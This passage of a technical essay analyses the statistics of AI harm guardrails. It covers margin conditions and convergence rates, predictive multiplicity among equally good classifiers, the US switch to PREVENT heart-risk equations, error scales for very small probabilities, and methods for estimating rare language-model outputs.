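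These results refuted the conjectures that no method could beat a rate of 1/n and that plug-in classifiers generally learn more slowly than *empirical risk minimisation*, which picks the decision rule with the fewest mistakes on past cases without estimating probabilities. Plug-in classifiers had looked worse because earlier analyses bounded their regret by the average distortion, which can never give a rate better than n^(−1/2). Audibert and Tsybakov note that the comparison was also unfair, because it assumed smooth probabilities for one method and a simple boundary between the two decisions for the other. Estimating probabilities first therefore need not make a guardrail's decisions worse.

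They also proved that if αβ ≤ d, no method can improve on the plug-in rate by more than a constant factor across all the problems that meet the assumptions. This result does not cover the super-fast rates. If past cases can be arbitrarily sparse in some regions, the best possible rate falls to n^(−(1+α)β/((2+α)β+d)), which is never faster than 1/n. At that rate, with d = 4, β = 2 and α = 1, halving the regret takes between five and six times as much data.

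Super-fast rates are unlikely for a guardrail. If the probability of harm rises smoothly from below the cutoff to above it, and actions occur throughout that range, some actions must have probabilities close to the cutoff. Audibert and Tsybakov show that α then cannot exceed 1, at least when β is 1 or more. Their example of a super-fast rate is a probability that touches the cutoff at a single point and is lower everywhere else, so the same decision is right almost everywhere. Larger values of α are also possible if the safe and dangerous actions form separate groups with nothing in between. But α = 1 is the sensible default, and a developer who assumes a larger value should have evidence of such a gap.

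The rates are not very informative about large neural networks. With a thousand features, β = 2 and α = 1, halving the regret would take 2^251 times as much data, so a network that learns at all must be using structure beyond smoothness. The relation between error and regret holds more generally than the rates do. *Fast rates for the classification of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths* (2026), a study of classifying randomly fluctuating curves, also finds that with α = 1 the regret falls as the square of the estimation error, apart from logarithmic factors. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) extends the idea to decisions on a continuous scale, with a condition that limits how common difficult states are.

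### When the cases in use differ from the training cases

A guardrail may be trained on one population of actions and used on another. In *Robust Transfer Learning with Unreliable Source Data*, Fan, Gao and Klusowski (2023) consider a large training set from the old population and a small one from the new. They assume that the same action's probability of harm differs by at most Δ between the two populations. Apart from logarithmic factors, the best achievable regret is then the smaller of two quantities: the regret from training on the new data alone, and the sum of the regret from training on the old data and a term proportional to Δ^(1+α).

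The shift thus has the same effect as a distortion of size Δ in the predictor, and no amount of old data removes it. With α = 1 and a shift of at most 0.1 points, the resulting loss is small. The classifier follows the estimate from the new data when that estimate is far from the cutoff. Otherwise it uses the decision learned from the old data, which are most useful near the cutoff.

This depends on knowing that the populations are similar. *Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (2026) proves that data from the old population cannot improve the rate unless we assume some relation between the two sets of probabilities. Wang and Ning instead assume that the boundary between the two decisions moves or rotates only in a few specified ways from the old population to the new one, so a small amount of new data is enough to find its new position. If this assumption is wrong, using the old data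 could give a worse result than ignoring it, so they also train a classifier on the new data alone and keep whichever classifier does best on held-out cases.

Their paper also distinguishes two meanings of "close to the boundary." An action's probability can be near the cutoff, or its description can resemble that of an action on the other side. Two commands that differ by one character may have probabilities of 0.01% and 20%. Neither is near the cutoff in the margin condition's sense, even though changing that character reverses the right decision.

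Other recent work applies margin conditions to related problems. *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (2026) treats using retrieved examples as adaptation to a new population, and uses both the ordinary margin condition and a local version for a subset of cases. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) derives fast rates for decision rules designed to withstand a range of shifts, apparently the first such result.

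### Estimating the density from data

The simplest way to estimate the density at the cutoff is to count the predictions in a window around c, then divide by the total number of cases and by the width of the window. If the predictions in the screening example were exact, a random sample of 10,000 actions would have about 80 predictions between 0.9% and 1.1%. That gives the correct density of 4, with a typical sampling error of about 11%.

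A wider window reduces the sampling error but may include cases unlike those at the cutoff. A window from 0% to 2% would include the 950,000 safe actions and give a density twelve times too high. It is therefore best to try several widths, starting with the largest distortion expected. Comparing the counts also gives a rough value for α. If doubling the width doubles the count, α is about 1, and if it quadruples the count, α is about 2. No finite sample can show how cases are distributed at ever smaller distances from the cutoff, but those distances matter little if the distortions are larger. It is also useful to count each side of the cutoff separately, because understatement reverses only decisions above the cutoff and overstatement only those below it.

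The margin condition concerns p, but the developer has only q. Suppose a predictor halves every probability in the screening example. The 40,000 actions around the cutoff now have predictions from 0.25% to 0.75%, so a developer who counts predictions between 0.9% and 1.1% finds none. The developer might conclude that there is a wide gap around the cutoff, even though the guardrail wrongly releases 20,000 actions, with a total regret of 5,000 units.

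A perfectly calibrated predictor can still give the wrong count of cases near the cutoff. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, study a similar quantity, the error rate of the best possible classifier, which also depends on how p is distributed. They give an example with two equally common classes that are perfectly distinguishable. A predictor that always reports 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions imply that the best possible classifier is wrong half the time, when the true error rate is zero. In the screening example, the same kind of predictor would report the average risk of 0.25% for every action. It would also be perfectly calibrated, but it would show no cases near the cutoff, and the guardrail would release everything, at a regret of 195,000 units.

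Less extreme predictors also group unlike cases together. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, bound the regret that remains after calibration. Let m be the calibrated prediction for a group of cases and V the variance of their true probabilities. The average regret in the group is then at most

½(K+L) × (√(V + (m−c)²) − |m−c|).

If half the actions in a group have a probability of 0.8% and half 1.2%, then m is 1%, and both the bound and the actual regret are 0.1 units per action. If the probabilities are 4.8% and 5.2%, the bound falls to 0.0025 units and the actual regret is zero. Variation within groups therefore matters most when the calibrated prediction is close to the cutoff. To estimate V, they divide the cases in each group by their features and compare how often the outcome occurs in each part. They tested six pretrained models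 on 14 hate-speech datasets. Their estimate of the remaining regret explained about half of the variation in how much additional training improved decisions beyond recalibration. Standard calibration errors and the Brier score explained at most a tenth.

Ushio and colleagues consider two ways to get closer to p. One is to average several independent labels for each case, which works for images that many people can classify. It is impractical for a cutoff of 1%, because estimating one action's probability with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points would take about 9,900 labels. The other is *isotonic calibration*, which sorts the cases by q and fits the non-decreasing curve that best matches the outcomes. It needs only one outcome per case, and Ushio and colleagues prove that their estimate then converges to the true value if the predictor ranks the cases correctly. Isotonic calibration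 would therefore correct the predictor that halves every probability, but it would not find the ten hidden actions, because the predictor ranks them below thousands of much safer actions.

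## Replacing one predictor with another and counting changed decisions

A developer who cannot observe p can still find out how much the decisions depend on chance differences in training by training several predictors that score almost equally well, applying the same cutoff to all of them, and counting the cases where the decisions differ. This method does not require a margin condition either.

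When one predictor puts an action below the cutoff and another puts it above, one of the two decisions is reversed, because p can be on only one side. If two predictors disagree on 2% of cases, the average of their reversal rates must be at least 1%. The true average may be higher, because both can be wrong about the same case. Suppose two predictors in the screening example have independent random noise around the cutoff, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Each reverses about 3,200 decisions, but they disagree on only about 4,500 actions. On about 930 others, most of them very close to the cutoff, both make the same wrong decision.

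### Ambiguity and discrepancy

*Predictive multiplicity* occurs when equally good models make conflicting predictions. Marx, Calmon and Ustun named it and proposed two ways to measure it in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019). They start with a baseline model, the one a developer would normally use, and choose a tolerance, such as one percentage point of additional error. Any model of the same type within that tolerance is a *competing model*. *Ambiguity* is the share of cases that at least one competing model decides differently from the baseline. *Discrepancy* is the largest share that any single competing model decides differently.

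Ambiguity can be much larger than discrepancy. In a small example from the paper, 100 cases fall into four equal groups, and four models are each wrong about a different group. All four are 75% accurate, and no other model of their type does better. Any two of them disagree only on the two groups that one or the other gets wrong, so the discrepancy is 50%. But the decision for every group depends on which model the developer picks, so the ambiguity is 100%.

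Two models that predict yes or no can disagree only where one of them is wrong. If the new model's error rate exceeds the baseline's by no more than a set tolerance, the share of predictions on which they disagree is therefore at most twice the baseline's error rate plus that tolerance. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) applies the same reasoning to software updates. *Churn* is the share of predictions that an update changes. An update that raises accuracy from 90% to 91% can change between 1% and 19% of predictions.

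Marx and colleagues measured discrepancy by using an optimisation program to find the competing model whose predictions differed most often from the baseline's. To measure ambiguity, they fitted, for each person in the data, the most accurate model that gave that person a different prediction from the baseline's. They counted the case as ambiguous if that model's error was within the tolerance. They used eight datasets on whether defendants and former prisoners would be rearrested or miss a court date. One contained 5,380 people whom courts had assessed with COMPAS, a commercial risk score. In that dataset, with a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Across the eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

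These models could disagree often because even the best one for the COMPAS data was wrong about a third of the time. In a related dataset on violent crime, competing models made conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African Americans, compared with 37.2% of white people.

### The range of probabilities a case can receive

Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, extended these measures to models that report probabilities. A case's *viable prediction range* runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any competing model gives it. To estimate the range, they refit the model to all the data while forcing it to give the case a particular probability, then check whether the overall loss is still within the tolerance. In their example, two models have log losses of 0.41 and 0.42 and make the same yes-or-no predictions, but one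 gives a certain case a probability of 9.3% and the other 40%, so a cutoff of 20% would lead to opposite decisions on that case.

In this version, ambiguity and discrepancy count the cases whose probability can change by at least a chosen amount. With a tolerance of 1% and a change of 20 percentage points, the results for three of their seven datasets were:

| Prediction | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
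|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Apnoea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest | 51.4% | 5.4% |

Almost every apnoea estimate could move by 20 points under some competing model, but no single competing model moved more than 1.2% of them by that much. Unusual cases were more ambiguous, while cases with more than 20 duplicates in the data were ambiguous less than 10% of the time. In simulated data, ambiguity rose from 1% to 21% as the two outcomes became harder to tell apart.

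The useful measure for a guardrail is how many actions have a range of predicted probabilities that includes the cutoff, not a fixed change of 20 percentage points. With a cutoff of 1%, an action whose range is 0.9% to 1.1% can be allowed or refused, while one whose range is 30% to 60% is always refused.

### Differences by chance and differences by search

Marx and colleagues also tried a method that any developer could use. They fitted 1,100 models to the COMPAS data with a standard software package, varying only the penalties on large coefficients. Ambiguity was 10% and discrepancy was 7%, compared with 44% and 17% from the deliberate search. They concluded that such a method can detect multiplicity but cannot rule it out.

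*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) divides the available methods into those that list all the competing models, those that sample them, and those that search for one with a particular property. Sampling shows which decisions are likely to change if the model is retrained, while searching shows which could change without the loss rising by more than the tolerance.

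The gap can be very large. In the screening example, the noise above raises log loss by only about 0.03%, and two predictors with such noise disagree on 0.45% of the actions. Now consider all predictors whose log loss is within 1% of the best possible, with no restriction on the probability assigned to each action. One of them reverses all 40,000 decisions around the cutoff, which uses only a fifth of the allowed increase in loss, and also causes about 6,800 of the safest actions to be refused needlessly. The discrepancy is therefore 4.7%, about ten times the disagreement by chance. The ambiguity is 100%, because a predictor can be wrong about any one action, even one with a probability of 20%, with almost no effect on its average loss.

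A real network cannot adjust each prediction separately, so these figures are upper limits. The sampled figure is the better guide if only chance during training determines which predictor a developer ends up with. The searched figure matters if something, such as deliberate steering, selects predictors for the decisions they produce.

### Language models and safety classifiers

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, measured differences that arise purely by chance. They trained a classifier of toxic text 40 times, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the initial weights and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as the published one. On average, two versions disagreed on 8.3% of the texts in four datasets, but 34.2% of the texts received conflicting decisions from at least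 two of the 35. For 16 versions of another classifier, the figures were 6.9% and 23.9%. Human annotators had judged some of the disputed texts unanimously. Several of the datasets were designed to be difficult for classifiers, so ordinary posts would probably produce fewer conflicts.

The share of texts with any conflict also depends on the number of models trained, because another model can add conflicts but never remove them. A figure for ambiguity therefore means little without the number of models. If the models differed only by random noise and the cases were evenly spread around the cutoff, 35 models would conflict on about 3.7 times as many cases as two would. Gomez and colleagues found a ratio of 4.1.

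Two predictors can flag similar numbers of cases and still disagree on many of them. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test of language models that answer from retrieved documents, the safety classifiers LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma flagged 14% and 17% of the answers. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa just under 0.5 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). These figures imply that the classifiers disagreed on about 14% of the answers. Some of these disagreements may arise because the classifiers define harm differently. In that case they are estimating different probabilities, and neither is necessarily wrong when they disagree.

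Totals also give only a range for churn. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of requests and its successor GPT-5 refused 1.2%. If both received the same requests, the decision changed for between 2.7% and 5.1% of them.

Decisions can change even when the predictor stays the same, so a developer should run the original predictor twice before attributing a disagreement to the replacement. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeatedly gave language models the same harmful requests and recorded whether they refused. Their decisions flipped at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0, the least random setting, and 19.4% at temperature 1.

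Another useful check is to reword the input. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) paraphrased texts for six guard models without changing the meaning. When the original score was between 0.25 and 0.75, the decision flipped 24% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. It flipped less than 1% of the time for texts the models had confidently rated safe, but 36% to 75% of the time for texts they had confidently rated unsafe. A score far from the cutoff therefore did not guarantee a stable decision.

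*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) points out that different models can make conflicting predictions about individuals even when all of the models are calibrated. It argues that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report how well those systems perform for specific individuals, and that measuring multiplicity is a suitable way to do so.

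### The change of US heart-risk equations

American doctors recently replaced a predictor that affects decisions about millions of people. They recommend statins, which lower cholesterol, partly based on a patient's estimated risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Under the 2018 guideline, they estimated this risk with the Pooled Cohort Equations, and the main cutoff was 7.5%. In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced new equations called PREVENT, which use data from more than three million people, include kidney function and leave out race. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026) reports that the old equations overestimate present-day risk by 40% to 80%.

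Using the new equations with the old cutoffs would have reduced the number of adults recommended for statins by 14 to 17 million, according to two national estimates cited in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026). *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* examined the same change in 50,123 patients at Vanderbilt primary care clinics. Their average estimated risk fell from 7.5% to 3.6%, and the number eligible for statins among those not already taking them fell by 78.2%.

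In March 2026 the *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* replaced the 2018 guideline, adopting PREVENT and lowering the cutoffs. The pocket edition, Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)*, lists the new categories as low risk below 3%, borderline from 3%, intermediate from 5% and high from 10%. It also gives the reasons for them: PREVENT's estimates are about 40% to 50% lower than those of the old equations, about as many adults reach 3% with PREVENT as reached 5% before, and trials had found that statins do more good than harm when the ten-year risk is 3% or more.

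The main cutoff fell by a third, from 7.5% to 5%. The estimates fell by more than that, so the new cutoff offset only part of the change. Diao and colleagues measured the two effects separately in national survey data on adults aged 30 to 79. Switching equations while keeping the 7.5% cutoff reduced the number of people taking or recommended statins by 10.4 million. Lowering the cutoff to 5% restored 7.4 million, leaving a net reduction of 3.0 million.

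That net figure combines a decrease of 5.3 million among people aged 40 to 75 with increases among younger and older people, to whom the previous guideline had not applied a risk cutoff. The share of Black adults taking or recommended for statins fell by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for white adults. Diao and colleagues attribute this to the removal of race from the equations. No single new cutoff could have restored all the old decisions, because the new equations also rank patients differently.

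The guideline also contains a weaker recommendation with additional criteria, including a 30-year risk of at least 10% for people aged 30 to 59. When everyone covered is included, Diao and colleagues found that the number of people taking statins or recommended for them rises by 20.8 million, mainly because of the 30-year criterion. Spitz and colleagues estimated an increase of 11.2 million, and a study that the American College of Cardiology summarised in *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) estimated nearly 25 million. The estimates differ mostly because the studies represent populations of different sizes. In all three, the share of the population rises by between 11 and 15 percentage points. Because this expansion comes mainly from a new rule, it does not measure the effect of replacing the predictor.

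The number of people eligible for treatment can stay almost the same when only the equations and the cutoff change. In an earlier study, Spitz and colleagues found that the 2025 guideline on high blood pressure, which adopted PREVENT with an adjusted cutoff and otherwise similar rules, barely changed that number.

If the old equations overestimated risk by 40% to 80%, an estimate of 7.5% corresponded to a true risk of 4.2% to 5.4%. Lowering the statin cutoff to 5% on accurate estimates would therefore start treatment at about the same true risk as before, which is a better reason for the change than keeping prescriptions up. Leaving the cutoff at 7.5% would have raised the true risk at which treatment starts, even though the benefits and harms of statins had not changed.

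The number of changed decisions does not show which equations are more accurate. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* compared both sets of predictions with patients' outcomes over ten years. The old equations overestimated risk in the whole population, but among patients who had not taken statins, PREVENT underestimated risk and the old equations were closer. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs to know the patient's risk without one, so for that purpose some of the predictions that looked too high may have been correct. The count also does not measure regret, the loss from making the wrong decision, which is small for a patient whose true risk is close to the right cutoff.

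### Errors that all the predictors share

When two predictors lead to different decisions, at least one of them is wrong, but they can also agree because they share an error. Refitting the old equations to the same data with a different random seed would not have revealed that they overestimate present-day risk, because every version would have overestimated it. If two predictors in the screening example both understate the risks around the cutoff by 0.1 points, they wrongly release the same 4,000 actions, and replacing one with the other changes no decisions. If both also fail to account for the theory that implies ten actions are dangerous, both will release those too.

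Developers who send disputed cases to people can still miss errors that all the models make. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, trained 100 versions of several language models, all with error rates within three percentage points of the best. They averaged the predictions of all 100 versions and referred a case to a human if the average was too close to the cutoff or changed too much when they slightly altered the input. In a test of recognising paraphrases, a strict enough standard reduced unreviewed errors from about 17% of cases to almost none. When they limited referrals to 15 percentage points more than the error rate, about 5% of cases in their experiments were still unreviewed errors. They note that models can agree and still all be wrong. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025)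 likewise says that comparing models cannot identify the cases that all of them get wrong.

Shared errors are common among language models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4%.

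Using models from different developers helps reveal disagreements to some extent. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) gave 6,000 prompts to seven models and found 509 that led at least one model to produce a harmful response. Of these, 18 led all seven models to produce one, and 43 led all three of Google's Gemma models to do so but none of the other four. A developer who compared only Gemma models would have seen no disagreement on those 43 prompts.

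But models from different developers can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that one of Google's models and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the developers had disclosed no connection between them. More accurate models also tended to agree more often when both were wrong, so disagreements can fall faster than errors as predictors improve.

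## Choosing an error scale for very small probabilities

A guardrail against catastrophic harm needs a much lower cutoff than the 1% used in the screening example. At 1%, an error of 0.01 percentage points that reverses the decision adds at most 0.01 units of regret. If the cutoff is 1 in 100,000, the same error can lead the guardrail to release an action whose risk is ten times the cutoff.

### One error on three scales

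Suppose releasing a harmful action causes a loss of 99,999 units and refusing a harmless one causes a loss of 1 unit, so the cutoff for refusing is a 1 in 100,000 probability of harm. One action has a reference probability of harm of 1 in 10,000, but the predictor reports 1 in 1,000,000. The guardrail therefore releases the action, with an expected loss of about 10 units. Refusing would have had an expected loss of about 1 unit, so the regret is 9 units.

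| Scale | Calculation | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | p − q | 0.000099 |
| Ratio | p/q | 100 |
| Log-odds | log-odds of p − log-odds of q | 4.6 |

The additive error is less than a hundredth of a percentage point, yet the predictor understates the risk a hundredfold.

For small probabilities, the log-odds error is almost exactly the logarithm of the ratio between the predicted and correct probabilities. This is no longer true if the predictor gives the chance that the action is safe. If it gives 99.9999% instead of 99.99%, the ratio is only 1.0001, while the log-odds error is still 4.6. Anyone who measures errors as ratios therefore has to use the probability of the rare outcome.

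This error barely changes the usual training losses. It raises the expected log loss by 0.00036 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms) and the expected Brier score by about 0.00000001. The opening error, 0.9% instead of 1.1%, raises them by 0.0002 nats and 0.000004. The new error is nearly twice as bad as the opening one by log loss, but about 1/400 as bad by Brier score.

Suppose a developer can guarantee that no prediction is wrong by more than δ. A prediction q then shows that the true probability p is below the cutoff only if q + δ is below it. If δ is larger than the cutoff, not even a prediction of zero justifies a release. A guarantee of 1 in 10,000 is therefore more than enough when the cutoff is 1%, but it cannot justify any release when the cutoff is 1 in 100,000.

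The choice of error scale matters for the Scientist AI because the accuracy argument of Bengio and colleagues assumes a shrinking additive error. From this they derive *epistemic caution*: for any small level ρ, a sufficiently trained predictor will almost never report a probability below ρ/2 when the reference probability is above ρ. The proof works only once the additive tolerance has fallen below ρ/2, which is 5 in a million when ρ is 1 in 100,000.

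A guarantee on the ratio is informative at every probability level, but it can be needlessly strict. Reporting 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 10 million is a hundredfold error, yet it changes no decision at a cutoff of 1 in 100,000. Regret depends on the additive error relative to the cutoff. With K = 1, K+L equals 1/c, so the earlier bound on average regret becomes the average distortion divided by the cutoff. A developer who knows the cutoff can work with additive errors as long as they are well below it. If users have many different cutoffs, or the developer doesn't know them, ratios or log-odds are safer.

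### Understating and overstating a risk

A hundredfold understatement and a hundredfold overstatement are equally large in log-odds, but most losses don't penalise them equally. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) use the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q the estimate. This loss depends only on the ratio p/q, so a hundredfold error counts as much at 1 in a billion as at 1 in 100,000. They rejected squared error because the most probable events would dominate the result.

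Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, place both losses in one family. Each is a weighted sum over cutoffs, with the weight on cutoff t proportional to 1/t^a. When probabilities are small, log loss also belongs to this family, with a = 1. Parulekar and Liu prove that overstating a probability by a given factor gives a larger loss than understating it by the same factor if a is below 1.5, and a smaller loss if a is above 1.5.

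| Loss | a | Penalty for a hundredfold overstatement, relative to a hundredfold understatement |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0 | 10,000 times |
| Log loss (small probabilities) | 1 | 26 times |
| Balanced | 1.5 | Equal |
| Itakura–Saito | 2 | 1/26 |

All four are proper scoring rules, so the choice would not affect a perfectly trained predictor. It does matter for a network that stops short of the minimum, because log loss pushes it much harder to remove a large false alarm than an equally large false reassurance about the same event.

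The asymmetry arises because a lower cutoff can mean either that a needless refusal is less bad or that a harmful release is worse. Log loss in effect corresponds to the first case, since it holds the severity of a harmful release constant. The Itakura–Saito loss fits the second case because it holds the severity of a needless refusal constant instead. A guardrail usually has a low cutoff because the harm would be terrible, so the Itakura–Saito loss is the better guide to its regret.

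### A refusal rule in log-odds

Bengio and colleagues' guardrail compares the predicted probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer, rather than applying a fixed cutoff to the probability of harm. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least α. (This α is unrelated to the exponent in the margin condition.) An answer passes only if releasing it multiplies the odds of harm by less than e^α.

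An α of 0.69 corresponds to doubling the odds. With this setting, the guardrail will release answers that raise the risk from 1 in 1,000,000 to almost 2 in 1,000,000, or from 1% to almost 1.98%. Over a million releases, the extra expected harms could reach about one in the first case and 9,800 in the second. To permit an absolute increase of 1 in 100,000 in both cases, α would have to be 2.4 at the lower baseline and 0.001 at the higher.

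The rule has two advantages. It isolates the risk that the answer adds, whereas a fixed cutoff of 1 in 100,000 would block every answer, however harmless, whenever the background risk was 1%. And if the predictor shifts both log-odds by the same amount, such as by understating them equally, their difference doesn't change, so the decision doesn't either.

An error in only one of the two estimates does not cancel. Suppose releasing an answer raises the probability of harm from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000, but the predictor gives 1 in 1,000,000 both times. Each estimate is within 0.0001 of the truth, but the computed increase in log-odds is zero instead of 4.6, so the guardrail releases the answer. A small bound on the predictor's additive error therefore does not guarantee a small error in the log-odds that the rule uses.

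Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the conservative choice, and say that situations where withholding is risky need a separate analysis. The hospital drug pump is one such situation. They also set a separate limit for the deployment as a whole, since many permitted increases can add up.

The log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite, so Bengio and colleagues *clip* extreme probabilities, replacing anything below a small number ε with ε and anything above 1−ε with 1−ε. As a result, the rule ignores changes in risk below ε. They do not say how small ε should be. If it is 1 in 100,000, an answer that raises the risk from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000 makes harm ten thousand times as likely, but the computed increase is zero.

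With α = 0.69, the guardrail then releases any answer with a risk below about 2 in 100,000, provided the baseline is below ε. At these low baselines, clipping turns the relative limit into a fixed cutoff of about 2ε. That may be sensible, because the absolute increase in risk it hides is small. But choosing ε means deciding how much harm is acceptable, so a developer should not choose it for numerical convenience.

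### How much data a tiny probability needs

If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1−p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n trials without an event, the 95% upper bound on its probability is therefore about 3/n. To show that a rate of harm is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs 300,000 trials with no harm. A single harmful result raises the bound to 4.7/n and the number of trials needed to about 470,000.

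*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) applies this reasoning to self-driving cars. It estimates that human drivers cause at most one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres. To show that a car is no worse, a manufacturer would have to drive it about 750 million kilometres without a fatal accident.

Suppose a tester checks the predictor that reported a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 when the true risk was 1 in 10,000. A tester who tries 1,000 actions with that true risk has a 90% chance of seeing no harm. It takes 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harm and so discovering the error. If the report were correct, confirming it would take 3 million trials. Even then, the bound would apply to the average risk of the tested actions, and a few of them could still be very dangerous.

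*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states the problem as an impossibility theorem. For a given limit on the number of trials, there is a rate of harm below which finding no harms is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are. The measured rate depends on how the tester defines harm. A stricter judge that also counts borderline answers finds more harms, which can raise the rate enough for a test to be informative, but the test then measures something milder than the harm that motivated it.

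### Estimating rare outputs of language models

When the event is an output of a language model, developers can sometimes do better than counting occurrences, because they can calculate the probability that the model produces a given text. In *importance sampling*, they draw outputs or inputs from an altered distribution in which the event is more common, then weight each result to correct for the change. If the event is a thousand times more common in the altered distribution, each occurrence counts for about a thousandth as much.

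Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, tested several methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a small transformer's top choice on random text. The transformers had one, two or four layers. The researchers chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, measured on about 4.3 billion random inputs, and allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model. On the four-layer model, the best method had a mean squared error of 2.81 in the natural logarithm of the probability, compared with 6.98 for guessing the same number every time. These correspond to typical errors of about fivefold and fourteenfold.

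The fivefold figure makes the methods look somewhat better than they are. Many estimates were zero, for which the logarithm is undefined, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. Their loss adds a small constant to t in the weight, which keeps the penalty for an estimate of zero finite.

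With that loss, they found that the ranking of methods depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized. Their new method did better than the strongest existing one on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older method did better because it tended to overestimate. The true values were also uncertain, since at 1 in a billion, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four events, which leaves a standard error of about 48%.

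Importance sampling usually has to find examples of the event, which is sometimes much harder than estimating its probability. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability that a random input gives it is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. For such cases they tried extrapolating from the model's internal activations, but this was less accurate than importance sampling in their experiments.

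Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked how dangerous the worst of many future requests would be. They measured how likely each of 100 to 1,000 requests was to produce a specific harmful answer, fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities, and extrapolated to estimate the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The average additive error was small, below 0.02, but on a logarithmic scale the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

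In another of their tests, which counted any answer containing a key term, the additive error was much larger, at 0.172, but the logarithmic error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. The first set of forecasts therefore looks far better when judged by additive error and far worse when judged by logarithmic error. Jones and colleagues report both errors for this reason.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. If 500 ordinary samples contained no harmful output, the upper bound on the probability of harmful output would be 0.6%, sixty times as high. The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

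Checking only one response per request can miss many of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 sampled responses. Harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

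*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 billion runs to estimate such a probability with a standard error of 10%. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on the small model GPT-2, the method used 128 samples per estimate, after a training stage. On average, 95% of its estimates were within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true probability, or a factor of about 16. Most of the events were simple, such as the appearance of a particular token, because Yang and colleagues needed a separate way to calculate the true probabilities.

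They warn that the method can fail without any visible sign. If the altered model never produces one of the ways the event can happen, the estimate will be too low, even though the samples look consistent with one another. An estimate accurate to within a factor of 16 is good enough to tell a risk of 1 in a billion from 1 in a million, but not to reliably tell whether a risk of 1 in 50,000 is above a cutoff of 1 in 100,000.

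*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent method. It samples from the original model, without training or altering it, and repeatedly shifts sampling effort towards partial answers that seem likely to lead to the event.

All these methods estimate how often a model will produce an output. They can't estimate how often a new chemical process will explode, since nobody can sample the outside world at will. A very small probability for such an event has to come from a theory or a calculation.

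### When the calculation may be wrong

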